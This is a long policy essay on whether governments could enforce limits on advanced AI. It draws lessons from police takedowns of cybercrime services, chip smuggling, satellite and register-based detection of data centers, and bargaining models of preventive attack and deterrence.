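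The largest operation began in December 2022, when American authorities seized 48 booter sites and announced six arrests. In May 2023 they seized 13 more, mostly replacements for the first group. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) describes a study by Anh Vu and colleagues that tracked the booters through both rounds of seizures.

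Darknet markets are websites where anonymous dealers sell drugs and other illegal goods, and customers leave ratings. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed several at once in Operation Onymous. In a 2017 paper, David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni studied the markets' dealers, listings and sales before and after the operation.

LockBit was the world's most active ransomware group until February 2024, when police from ten countries took over its website and 34 servers. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. LockBit's developers supplied the software, and other criminals, known as affiliates, broke into the victims' computers and gave LockBit a fifth of the ransom. LockBit's activity fell after the takeover, according to figures the British police later published.

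| Operation | Drop | Recovery | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 booters, December 2018 | Attacks down by a third | At least 10 weeks | Surviving booters |
| 48 booters, December 2022 | Attacks down by 20–40% | About six weeks at most; over half of the sites returned, typically within a day | Rival booters; returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors |
| 13 booters, May 2023 | Little change in attacks | All the booters returned, typically within two days | New addresses |
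| Darknet markets, November 2014 | Many dealers quit, but prices did not rise | About two months | Agora and Evolution, two markets the police had missed |
| LockBit, February 2024 | Attacks in Britain down 73%; affiliates down from 194 to 69 | Website back in five days; new version after 19 months | RansomHub and other groups |

The second round of seizures against booters achieved much less than the first. By then, operators expected to lose their web addresses and could set up new ones quickly. But some operators left the business, and customers became more worried about getting caught, so repeated seizures had some effect that a count of attacks doesn't capture.

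### Servers and reputations

Closing one booter damages its owner's business much more than it reduces attacks. A booter that returned after a day had lost most of its visitors, because customers didn't know the new address or suspected that the police were running the site. Total attacks fell far less than visits to the returning sites did, most likely because customers went to a competitor.

LockBit suffered similarly when police put its affiliates' nicknames on its own website and revealed that it had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. In May 2024 they also named its leader. Affiliates who feared exposure had good reason to leave, and victims had less reason to pay. The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that LockBit's income fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024. Total ransom payments to all groups fell by 35% that year, to $814 million,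 so other groups did not simply collect the money LockBit lost. However, more victims were also refusing to pay, and LockBit was active again by autumn 2025.

In 2017, Dutch police exploited customers' tendency to move to another darknet market when one closes. They secretly took control of a market called Hansa before American authorities closed AlphaBay, the largest one. AlphaBay's users looked for a replacement, and registrations at Hansa rose eightfold. The police recorded the newcomers' messages and delivery addresses for weeks before closing Hansa too. The researchers Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh found that AlphaBay's dealers mostly kept their names when they moved to another market, while many of Hansa's dealers changed theirs and so gave up the good ratings that brought them customers.

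Some staff are also harder to replace than the machines. Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who maintain booters' servers. The work takes some technical skill but is tedious and low-status, so few people who can do it want to.

### Ephedrine and AI chips

AI chips are much like ephedrine in 1995, because the supply of each passes through a chokepoint. The history of methamphetamine suggests that controls on such a supply can have a large effect within weeks, but that the effect will shrink once producers find a new source or recipe. For AI, the new source might be Huawei and the new recipe a training method that needs fewer chips. Designing and producing a competitive chip takes far longer than finding another way to make a drug, so a chip shortage should last longer than 18 months. The shortage would also take longer to have an effect, because chips, unlike ephedrine,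 aren't used up.

Seizing smuggled chips is more like seizing cocaine, since the smuggler can order more as long as somebody will sell them. But a chip smuggler can afford to lose a much smaller share of shipments. A kilogram of cocaine that costs about $2,000 in Colombia sells for roughly $27,000 wholesale in the United States. If there were no other expenses, a trafficker could lose 92% of shipments and still break even. Smuggled AI chips sell for only 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who pays that price would start losing money once police seized between a third and half of the chips.

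Known seizures are far below that share, and smugglers could raise their prices if losses grew. Still, seizing one in three chip shipments would put much more pressure on smugglers than seizing one in three cocaine shipments. Enforcers can also use the markup as a rough measure of their success. Methamphetamine prices tripled when the 1995 seizures caused a shortage, while the smaller markup on smuggled chips suggests that buyers can still find a seller fairly easily.

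### Recipes and weights

Model weights are more like a recipe than an ingredient, because anyone who has them can copy them. In September 2022, somebody leaked the program that affiliates of the LockBit group used to build their ransomware. Other criminals began using it within weeks, and when police seized LockBit's servers in 2024, those criminals still had their copies.

Fear and distrust would also deter people less from copying weights than from buying drugs. A drug buyer relies on the dealer's reputation because the powder might be anything. Someone who downloads a published model can check its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, against the one the developer published. If the two match, the file is genuine, even if it came from a stranger. A new host of a banned model therefore doesn't need years of good reviews to attract users. The police could still scare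 people away by running fake download sites that record who visits, as British police have done with fake booter sites.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are more like booters. They need servers, payments and steady customers. Closing one would probably reduce use, but only briefly, while its customers found another. The drop would last longer if few other companies had enough chips to serve them.

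## Can enforcers find what has been rebuilt?

Police found the returning booters because a booter has to advertise its address to customers. An AI data center doesn't have to advertise its location, so anyone who wants to attack or seize a rebuilt one has to find it through its buildings, electricity use, suppliers or staff. Most of these clues get weaker as the site gets smaller.

### What outsiders can see at each size

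An H100 draws between 1 and 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them draws up to 130 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what data centers of several sizes would look like from above. The table adds the time each site would need for two training runs, at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume. The smaller run is at the upper limit in the MIRI draft, and the larger one is at the limit in two other proposals.

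| H100 chips | Power | What shows from above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container | 4 months | 300 years |

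Satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and few American commercial buildings that small have cooling towers. In a small test, the researcher Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Infrared images can help show whether a known site is running, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. But many other buildings give off as much heat as a small data center.

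Electricity records are useful for finding sites of similar size, because AI chips draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate that roughly 500 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give the estimate's range as 335 to 1,325 and note that it probably missed many corporate and Chinese sites. Developers have also built a great deal since then, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts. Inspectors could still check a few thousand sites, but not the millions of customers that use as much power as 100 chips.

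The treaty's limit therefore matters as much as the quality of the satellites. A site barely large enough for satellites to detect could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in 28 hours but would need three years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The higher limit is much easier to police but allows much more capable models.

### Following chips instead of buildings

Three large studies of how to verify an AI agreement conclude that enforcers should mainly track chips. Scher and Thiergart think that a search might find secret data centers with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements to stronger methods. The third study, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would combine supply records, intelligence, power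 monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They consider their plan technically sufficient today but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. The draft bars unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times that size or larger, so the plan depends heavily on knowing where the chips went.

Sales records cover most of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would limit any hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still a very high limit.

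The totals are uncertain too. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total, to the count of chips without a named owner. The error was about as large as the amount Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch had located sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest ones. Tracking chips is harder in a country that doesn't cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls checking how chips are used inside China "structurally very difficult", because buyers can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide the real owner.

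Documents can reveal purchases too small for a satellite to detect. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China. Documents also reveal very large projects. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes how Bloomberg learned of planned sites in western China that local authorities had approved. One site was to hold about 80,500 of the chips. These were plans, so they don't prove the owners ever got the chips. A government that expected an attack would presumably stop publishing such approvals.

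### How a fixed ability drops out of sight

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts today. An equally long training run will need less power later, because better methods need less computation and newer chips do more computation per watt.

The table starts from the usual estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which RAND also found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that whole systems did 34% more work per watt each year. Scher and Thiergart use faster rates, with methods improving threefold and chips doing 60% more work per watt each year.

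| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Below 10 MW after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods halve the compute every 8 months; same old chips | 46 MW | 16 MW | 6 MW | 30 months |
| The same, with 34% more work per watt each year | 34 MW | 9 MW | 2 MW | 23 months |
| Scher and Thiergart's rates | 27 MW | 6 MW | 1 MW | 20 months |

An enforcer who relied on satellites would therefore have roughly two years before the training run fit in a building that satellites might miss. Cutting off new chips would add some months, since the owner would be limited to the old chips in the first row. If AI keeps speeding up its own research, better methods might halve the compute needed every four months. Even an owner with old chips would then need less than 10 megawatts after about 15 months.

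These figures apply to a fixed level of AI ability. A project that wants to lead the world needs more power every year, because its rivals also benefit from better methods. The leading AI supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025 and would need 9,000 by June 2030 if past trends continued. Enforcers can expect to keep detecting projects of that size for a long time. That helps MAIM, which aims to stop a rival from pulling far ahead, more than it helps a moratorium meant to keep everyone below the same level for decades.

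Splitting up a training run also makes it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers now prefer a few big sites for convenience, but Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to push violators toward covert, scattered ones.

If an enforcer has a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, independently of the others, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one. That is good enough for an inspector, who needs one clear violation to accuse a government. But on average the enforcer finds only two of the sites, so an air force would be unable to target 90% of the chips.

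### Whistleblowers and spies

Insiders can reveal a site that satellites would miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the workers who build and maintain data centers. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. A government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true chance might be much lower. Fewer people may also be needed as AI takes over more of the research, a risk that Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

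Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors, and meet the inspectors regularly. An engineer who knew of 30,000 chips could then notice that the company had declared only 20,000. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Both methods could start soon because they need no new technology, but they depend on the government giving inspectors access to its citizens.

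Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also flood agencies with disinformation and noise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies improve how they collect and analyze intelligence on foreign AI development.

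### How much could stay hidden

The most optimistic recent estimate comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters think the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because they could use customer records and giant data centers are easy to see. In an interview summary about the same plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

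The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If it is a share of the world's 20.2 million, it is about 300,000, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. If it is a share of the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China, it is about 42,000, enough to finish the run in less than seven hours.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about this because the monitored projects keep advancing under Plan A. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hidden chips would be more dangerous under an indefinite ban because no other projects would be advancing. Astral Codex Ten adds that such agreements become impossible to verify once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns.

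Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think a state trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their ratings are judgments based on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Neither estimate gives the probability that an enforcer would find one particular secret site, which is what a government planning a second strike would most want to know.

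### After the first attack

The first attack usually hits sites that their owners weren't trying to hide. Afterward, the owners have a strong reason to scatter their chips and stop talking about them. Yandex's three supercomputers, now at undisclosed sites, probably draw only a few megawatts, too little for satellites to find them reliably.

The enforcer also loses sources of information that depend on the country's cooperation. It needs access to the country's airspace to fly drones and survey aircraft, help from its power companies to get electricity records, and permission to send in inspectors. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since 2025. That leaves satellites, spies and any records held by suppliers in other countries, and satellites are the least able of these to find small sites.

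An owner who moves and rebuilds gives enforcers new opportunities, because they have to transport servers, hire electricians and order transformers, often in a hurry. Germany lost its last Norwegian heavy water during such a move. But these opportunities are brief, and an enforcer who isn't already watching will probably miss them.

### A register made in advance

A register of chips would help most if governments created it before any attack, while owners still had little reason to lie. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart rate such a register as highly feasible within a year. Many of the chips already in use would be hard to trace, but new chips would be easier to trace because fewer than 20 factories make them. In 2025 CNAS proposed a partial version, in which companies would notify the US government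 whenever a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or resold.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 1% of them, enough for a cluster of 10,000. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random from the register and asked to see them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A single missing chip might be a clerical error, so they would need to investigate further. The chips would also need identifiers harder to fake than the stickers in the Super Micro case.

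After an attack, the enforcer could use the register to work out how many chips might be left to find. If it listed 200,000 chips and inspectors or spies could confirm that 150,000 had been destroyed, the owner could have at most 50,000 of the registered chips. Without a register, the enforcer would have to start from estimates as rough as Epoch AI's for smuggled chips.

A register can't show where missing chips went, and it leaves out smuggled chips and any that a country makes in an unmonitored factory. Location checks on exported chips could keep the register up to date between inspections, but only for chips that stay connected.

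### When inspection exposes a country to attack

A register of every large data center is also a list of targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A government will limit its weapons only if it can tell whether its rival is doing the same, so inspections have to reveal a minimum amount of information. But the same information may help one side plan an attack on the other, so there is also a maximum that each side can safely reveal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system is acceptable, and both sides keep arming even though they would be better off with an agreement.

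Disclosing the locations of data centers could help an attacker. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could also reduce the risk to data centers. The comparison is less reassuring for a weaker state. Both superpowers could have retaliated even after a surprise attack, but a country with a few large data centers and no nuclear weapons could lose most of its computing power in one night. Iran has already complained that inspections of its nuclear program create a similar risk.

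Better technology might lower the minimum. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove roughly where they are without revealing their exact building, which would be enough to show that nobody had smuggled them abroad. Showing what the chips are doing is harder, because model weights, data and code are more sensitive than a data center's address. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests hardware that runs a test both sides have approved and reveals only the result, but says today's versions probably could not withstand every government's spies. Experts' estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

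The threat of attack can make the problem worse by making countries less willing to reveal what they have. Under the MIRI draft, a government would declare its clusters to a coalition that could later bomb them if it suspected a violation. A government that intended to comply would still have to trust the coalition not to act on a mistake or a false accusation. MAIM's threat doesn't depend on a treaty, so a state that declared its data centers would be giving their locations to the rivals threatening to sabotage them.

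## Can a government or coalition keep enforcing for years?

Even an enforcer that finds every rebuilt data center must decide each time whether to attack. The second attack may require more resources than the first and achieve less, and the leaders who ordered the first may have left office. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

### Attack, bargain or accept

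*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models two states that bargain over everything they dispute. One is trying to build nuclear weapons. The other monitors the program and, in each period, can either attack or offer a settlement and wait. If the program succeeds, the balance of power shifts and the second state has to concede more from then on.

Suppose the watcher knows that the program is in its last stage. It attacks if

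λδ/(1 − δ) × (S − C) > 1 − w

Here λ is the chance that the program succeeds in the next year, and δ is how much the watcher values next year relative to this one. S is the share of the disputed stakes the watcher would lose to a successful rival, C is the combined yearly cost of war to both sides, and w is what the watcher would get from fighting, after its own costs. The left side is the benefit of stopping the program. The right side is what the watcher gives up by fighting now, because a rival that expects to succeed soon may accept very poor terms until then.

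With invented but plausible values (λ = 0.25, δ = 0.95, S = 0.3, C = 0.06 and w = 0.87), the left side of the inequality is 1.14 and the right side is 0.13, so the watcher attacks. If each side lost 14% of the stakes from war instead of 3%, the left side of the inequality would fall to about 0.1 and the right side would rise to 0.24, so the watcher would tolerate the program. The watcher never attacks if the two sides' combined losses from war would be larger than the loss it fears from the program.

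The watcher is often unsure how far the program has come, and it grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news of success. Suppose the program has a 30% chance each year of finishing its first stage and a 10% chance of finishing its second. After one year without such news, the chance that it has reached the second stage is 28%. After five years the chance is 77%, and the watcher may attack on suspicion alone, even though the program might still be in its first stage. If the second stage is easier, with a 50% chance of success each year, the chance that the program is in that stage never rises above 43%, because a program that had reached it would probably have succeeded already. If the last stage of AI development is fast, a rival may similarly get little warning.

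AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that AI projects are harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. This difficulty is dangerous because, in Bas and Coe's model, poor intelligence makes mistaken attacks more likely.

Better intelligence about a program, or a long delay to it, can also lead an enforcer to wait, sometimes long enough for the program to succeed. An enforcer that expects good information can hold off on acting, and one that sees the program slow down a lot feels less urgency. Export controls that delay a rival's AI might therefore also lead the enforcer to put off harder decisions.

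Governments have usually chosen to wait rather than attack. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's test of the model on 219 cases. States attacked in about 6% of the cases in which a nuclear program seemed less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of the others. The difference fits the model but is based on at most about thirteen attacks.

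### When the target rebuilds

In the model, the first attack settles the dispute for good, but real attacks often don't. For example, Bas and Coe count Iraq's nuclear program in their data as starting over after Israel bombed Osirak in 1981. An enforcer may then have to decide again whether to attack, with different downsides.

Suppose the enforcer would lose 8 units a year by letting the target have the capability, measured in whatever units its leaders use to compare money, lives and influence. The enforcer loses 25% more with each strike than with the last, because the target has learned to defend itself and the enforcer's allies are losing patience. Each strike also delays the target 20% less than the one before.

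| Strike | Cost | Years of delay | Cost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Second | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 15.6 | 1.9 | 8.1 |

This enforcer strikes twice and then accepts the capability. A deal that set it back 4 units a year would have been worse for it than the first strike but better than the second. The target can do the same calculation. If it expects the enforcer to give up after two strikes, it has good reason to endure both.

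The burden of enforcement doesn't have to grow over time. The attacks on the Leuna oil plant became more effective as they continued, because each recovery began from a weaker position. But the Allies were already in an all-out war with Germany, so another raid did them no extra diplomatic harm, whereas an enforcer that wants to stay at peace suffers that harm each time it acts.

### A nuclear rival, a weaker state and a private group

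War with a nuclear-armed rival could be so destructive that an open attack makes sense only if the enforcer fears losing nearly everything otherwise. People disagree about whether advanced AI poses that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it could not. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Delaney also thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed.

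If Fearon is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from falling behind, and so less reason to attack the leader. He also thinks a nuclear state could answer any kind of threat over a vital interest by raising the risk of nuclear war. An enforcer could probably keep up export controls and covert sabotage against a nuclear-armed rival for years, but regular bombing would be far too dangerous.

An enforcer can attack a weak state more often than a strong one, as the United States and Israel have attacked Iran. Or it can simply cut off the weak state's imported and rented chips. But being much stronger also makes bargaining harder, because the weak state may doubt that the enforcer will leave it alone if it complies.

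The bargaining model fits private groups poorly. A government can agree to close its data centers, but nobody can sign an agreement for every chip smuggler or everyone who has copied a model's weights. The enforcer has to bargain with the governments whose courts and police have power over these people. Police campaigns can last for decades because they have permanent budgets and rarely risk war, but governments have enforced drug bans for that long without ending the drug trade.

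### Escalation, civilians and the law

Each additional attack could escalate the conflict. If every round had a 3% chance of starting a major war, the chance would be 26% over ten rounds and 60% over thirty. Leaders might accept the risk of one round but never agree to the combined risk. This calculation treats the rounds as independent, which they aren't really, because earlier attacks affect how the target responds to later ones. A target that has tolerated several attacks may tolerate the next, or it may conclude that the attacks will never stop and hit back harder. Russia and Ukraine have been retaliating for strikes on data centers since September, and Iran's response to American and Israeli bombing included the drone attacks on Amazon.

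Covert sabotage seems safer. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, RAND researcher Karl Mueller expects that some subtle or ambiguous attacks would carry little risk of a nuclear response. But nobody knows in advance how far an attack can go before it provokes one, and attacks small enough to hide may also do little damage. If the target identifies the attacker, Mueller thinks it may suspect that the attacker is preparing for war.

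Repeated attacks also repeatedly harm people who have nothing to do with the forbidden project, such as Yandex's customers in October. An enforcer could try to hit only the machines used for training, but a developer can use the same chips to serve customers. As more hospitals, banks and government offices rely on AI, it becomes harder to present the next attack as a limited measure against one project.

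International law is a further obstacle. Mueller distinguishes preemptive war, in which a state strikes because its enemy is about to, from preventive war, in which it fights now because it expects to be worse off later. Preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't, and an unfinished data center seldom looks like an imminent attack. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the Osirak raid. The Council can authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution against themselves.

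Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments recognize the danger, and argue that a bid for total dominance through AI could itself count as an act of war. A treaty could also help with the legal problem, since states that joined the MIRI draft agreement would have accepted in advance that others might act against a violation, though states that never joined would not have.

### How support wears out

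The sanctions on Iraq were among the strictest ever, but support for them still declined within a decade. The Security Council imposed them in August 1990, and in 1991 made disarmament a condition for lifting them. Ordinary Iraqis suffered badly, so from 1996 the UN let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to pay for food and medicine. A UNICEF survey in 1999 reported that child deaths had more than doubled. Later surveys did not confirm this, and researchers now think that the Iraqi government manipulated the data, but at the time the figure greatly weakened support for the sanctions. In December 1999 the Council removed the limit on oil sales and created a new inspection agency. Russia, China and France abstained.

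By then enforcement had left Iraq with no nuclear program, but this success made enforcement harder to sustain. Governments that wanted trade with Iraq could see the business they were losing, but not the weapons program that sanctions might be preventing. American and British aircraft kept bombing Iraqi air defenses for years while the coalition behind the sanctions weakened. A successful AI moratorium would have the same difficulty, because the longer its members went without a disaster, the more they would notice the medicines and profits they had given up.

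American chip policy shows that an enforcer can waver without pressure from allies. The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on which Nvidia chips China may buy, and none of the changes followed Chinese compliance with an American demand to limit AI. If officials can't keep a stable policy on chip sales, which carry no risk of war, they will probably find it harder to keep one on bombing.

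The costs also fall unevenly. Under a chip ban, Nvidia loses sales in China and ASML loses work on machines it has already sold there, while most other companies in the coalition lose little. Nvidia and ASML therefore have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions. A government could compensate them or promise them other buyers. The current shortage of AI chips makes this easier because Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere. An enforcement campaign that began during a glut would have less support from the industry.

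### Can a threat make the attacks unnecessary?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid most of these burdens by deterring dangerous projects before anyone has to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. If a rival misjudges the threat to its AI project, a small act of sabotage can warn it before anything worse happens. The threat can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the project fails either way.

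In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded that such threats would be coercive and unstable. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to start one. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

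Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think states will plan sabotage anyway, and that agreed escalation steps would make it less chaotic. Their reply is strong if governments already see AI as a threat to their survival. Mazarr finds little sign that they do. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. If that is true, openly threatening sabotage could create the fear it is supposed to manage.

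Mazarr proposes a "resilient equilibrium" in which both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI research, and make their societies better able to withstand AI-related disasters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against new AI weapons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

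Resilience is easier to sustain than a bombing campaign because nobody has to decide every year whether to risk a war. Its benefits may also grow as the technology gets more dangerous. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that the ability to recover matters more when AI risks are severe and spread easily between systems. But resilience doesn't stop anyone from getting a restricted capability. Scattered, hardened and well-defended data centers would also be harder to shut down if the AI itself became the danger, even if both governments wanted to stop it.

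Mazarr's argument also depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. Mueller's chapter assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s. The evidence from late 2026 that AI is speeding up its own development makes both assumptions less likely to hold. A short transition would leave less time to harden power grids and hospitals, but a campaign of sabotage wouldn't have to last as long.

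Mueller compares three ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure rivals that they have nothing to fear. These methods can interfere with each other. A bunker protects a data center but also makes rivals more suspicious, and sharing technology may calm a rival while making it better able to attack. A threatened state can use all three, so an enforcer planning a long campaign should expect its target to become harder to hit, more ready to retaliate and possibly more willing to talk.

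### What makes a target stop

A frightened government won't necessarily give in. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count. The counts probably understate the effect of threats, since they can miss a government that backs down before anyone threatens it openly. But Pauly thinks that many threats fail even though the target believes them, because it expects to suffer whether or not it complies, and that making the threats harsher won't fix this.

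Preparations that make an attack more believable also make a promise not to attack less believable, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A target may fear that the enforcer will keep punishing it over other demands, that another country will attack anyway, or that confessing will reveal new offenses and lead to more demands.

All three have affected nuclear negotiations. South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear weapons to escape sanctions, because foreign governments also demanded an end to apartheid. Saddam Hussein concluded that Iraq would remain under sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors. Before Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, the United States and Britain kept opponents of a deal out of the talks and showed Libya what they already knew about the program, so that Libya had less to lose by admitting to it. For the 2015 agreement with Iran,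 American negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy.

Any government that gives up an AI program will know that enforcers did not always keep their side of these bargains. American and British aircraft helped overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, eight years after his deal, and the United States left the Iranian agreement after three years.

Threats sometimes work without much reassurance, but the resulting concession can be partial and hard to verify. Pauly thinks the American invasion of Iraq frightened Iran into scaling back its weapons research in 2003, although Iran kept part of the program and made it easier to deny. A frightened government could similarly use chip smuggling and hidden data centers to keep part of an AI program.

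Inducements can make compliance more attractive. For AI, they might include chips for approved uses, access to models running in another country, or a share of the economic gains. Mueller thinks benefits work best if they continue only while the recipient complies. A provider can withdraw access to a hosted model, but a shipment of chips stays useful for years.

A target sometimes gives up its program because of a change of government. According to Pauly, South Africa dismantled its bombs largely because its white leaders didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit them, so foreign pressure had little to do with it. Enforcers can rarely count on such a change. Demanding one removes any reason for the current government to comply, and trying to impose one on a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Elections can also change the enforcer's policy, as they did with the Iran nuclear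 agreement.

### When force helps an agreement

In a later theory of nuclear deals, Bas and Coe find that two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states won't accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and that the ability to disable a violator's project makes an agreement enforceable. But the cost doesn't have to come from bombing, since in the theory, deals made early in a program rely on sanctions, while late deals rely on the threat of immediate attack.

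Deals are most likely very early or very late. A late deal has to be more generous, because the target is close to success and has more to give up. A state that expects generous terms later will therefore refuse an early deal and keep working. MIRI wants limits long before anyone is close to superintelligence, but China or the United States has less reason to sign now if it expects better terms just before a breakthrough. MAIM may encourage such waiting, because it reserves the harshest threats for the last stage.

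AI may differ from nuclear weapons because a state could be harmed by the AI it succeeds in building. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root uses game theory to show how shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make rivals more willing to cooperate. Other countries need fewer threats to stop a government that fears its own project, and that government has less reason to resume the project when they lose interest in enforcement.

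Using force while the target is cooperating destroys trust. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before Iran's next planned round of talks with the United States, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam's security services. These reports supported his claim that the inspectors were working for his enemies.

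A compute limit also makes it hard to assure countries that they won't face further demands if they comply, because the limit has to keep falling as training methods improve. A country could obey today's limit and still have to give up more chips next year. To make that acceptable, the coalition would have to agree in advance on how the limit may change, and apply each reduction to its own members too.

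The MIRI draft puts conditions on the use of force but doesn't always require the coalition's approval. A government could therefore satisfy the coalition's council and still fear an attack by a member that disagreed.
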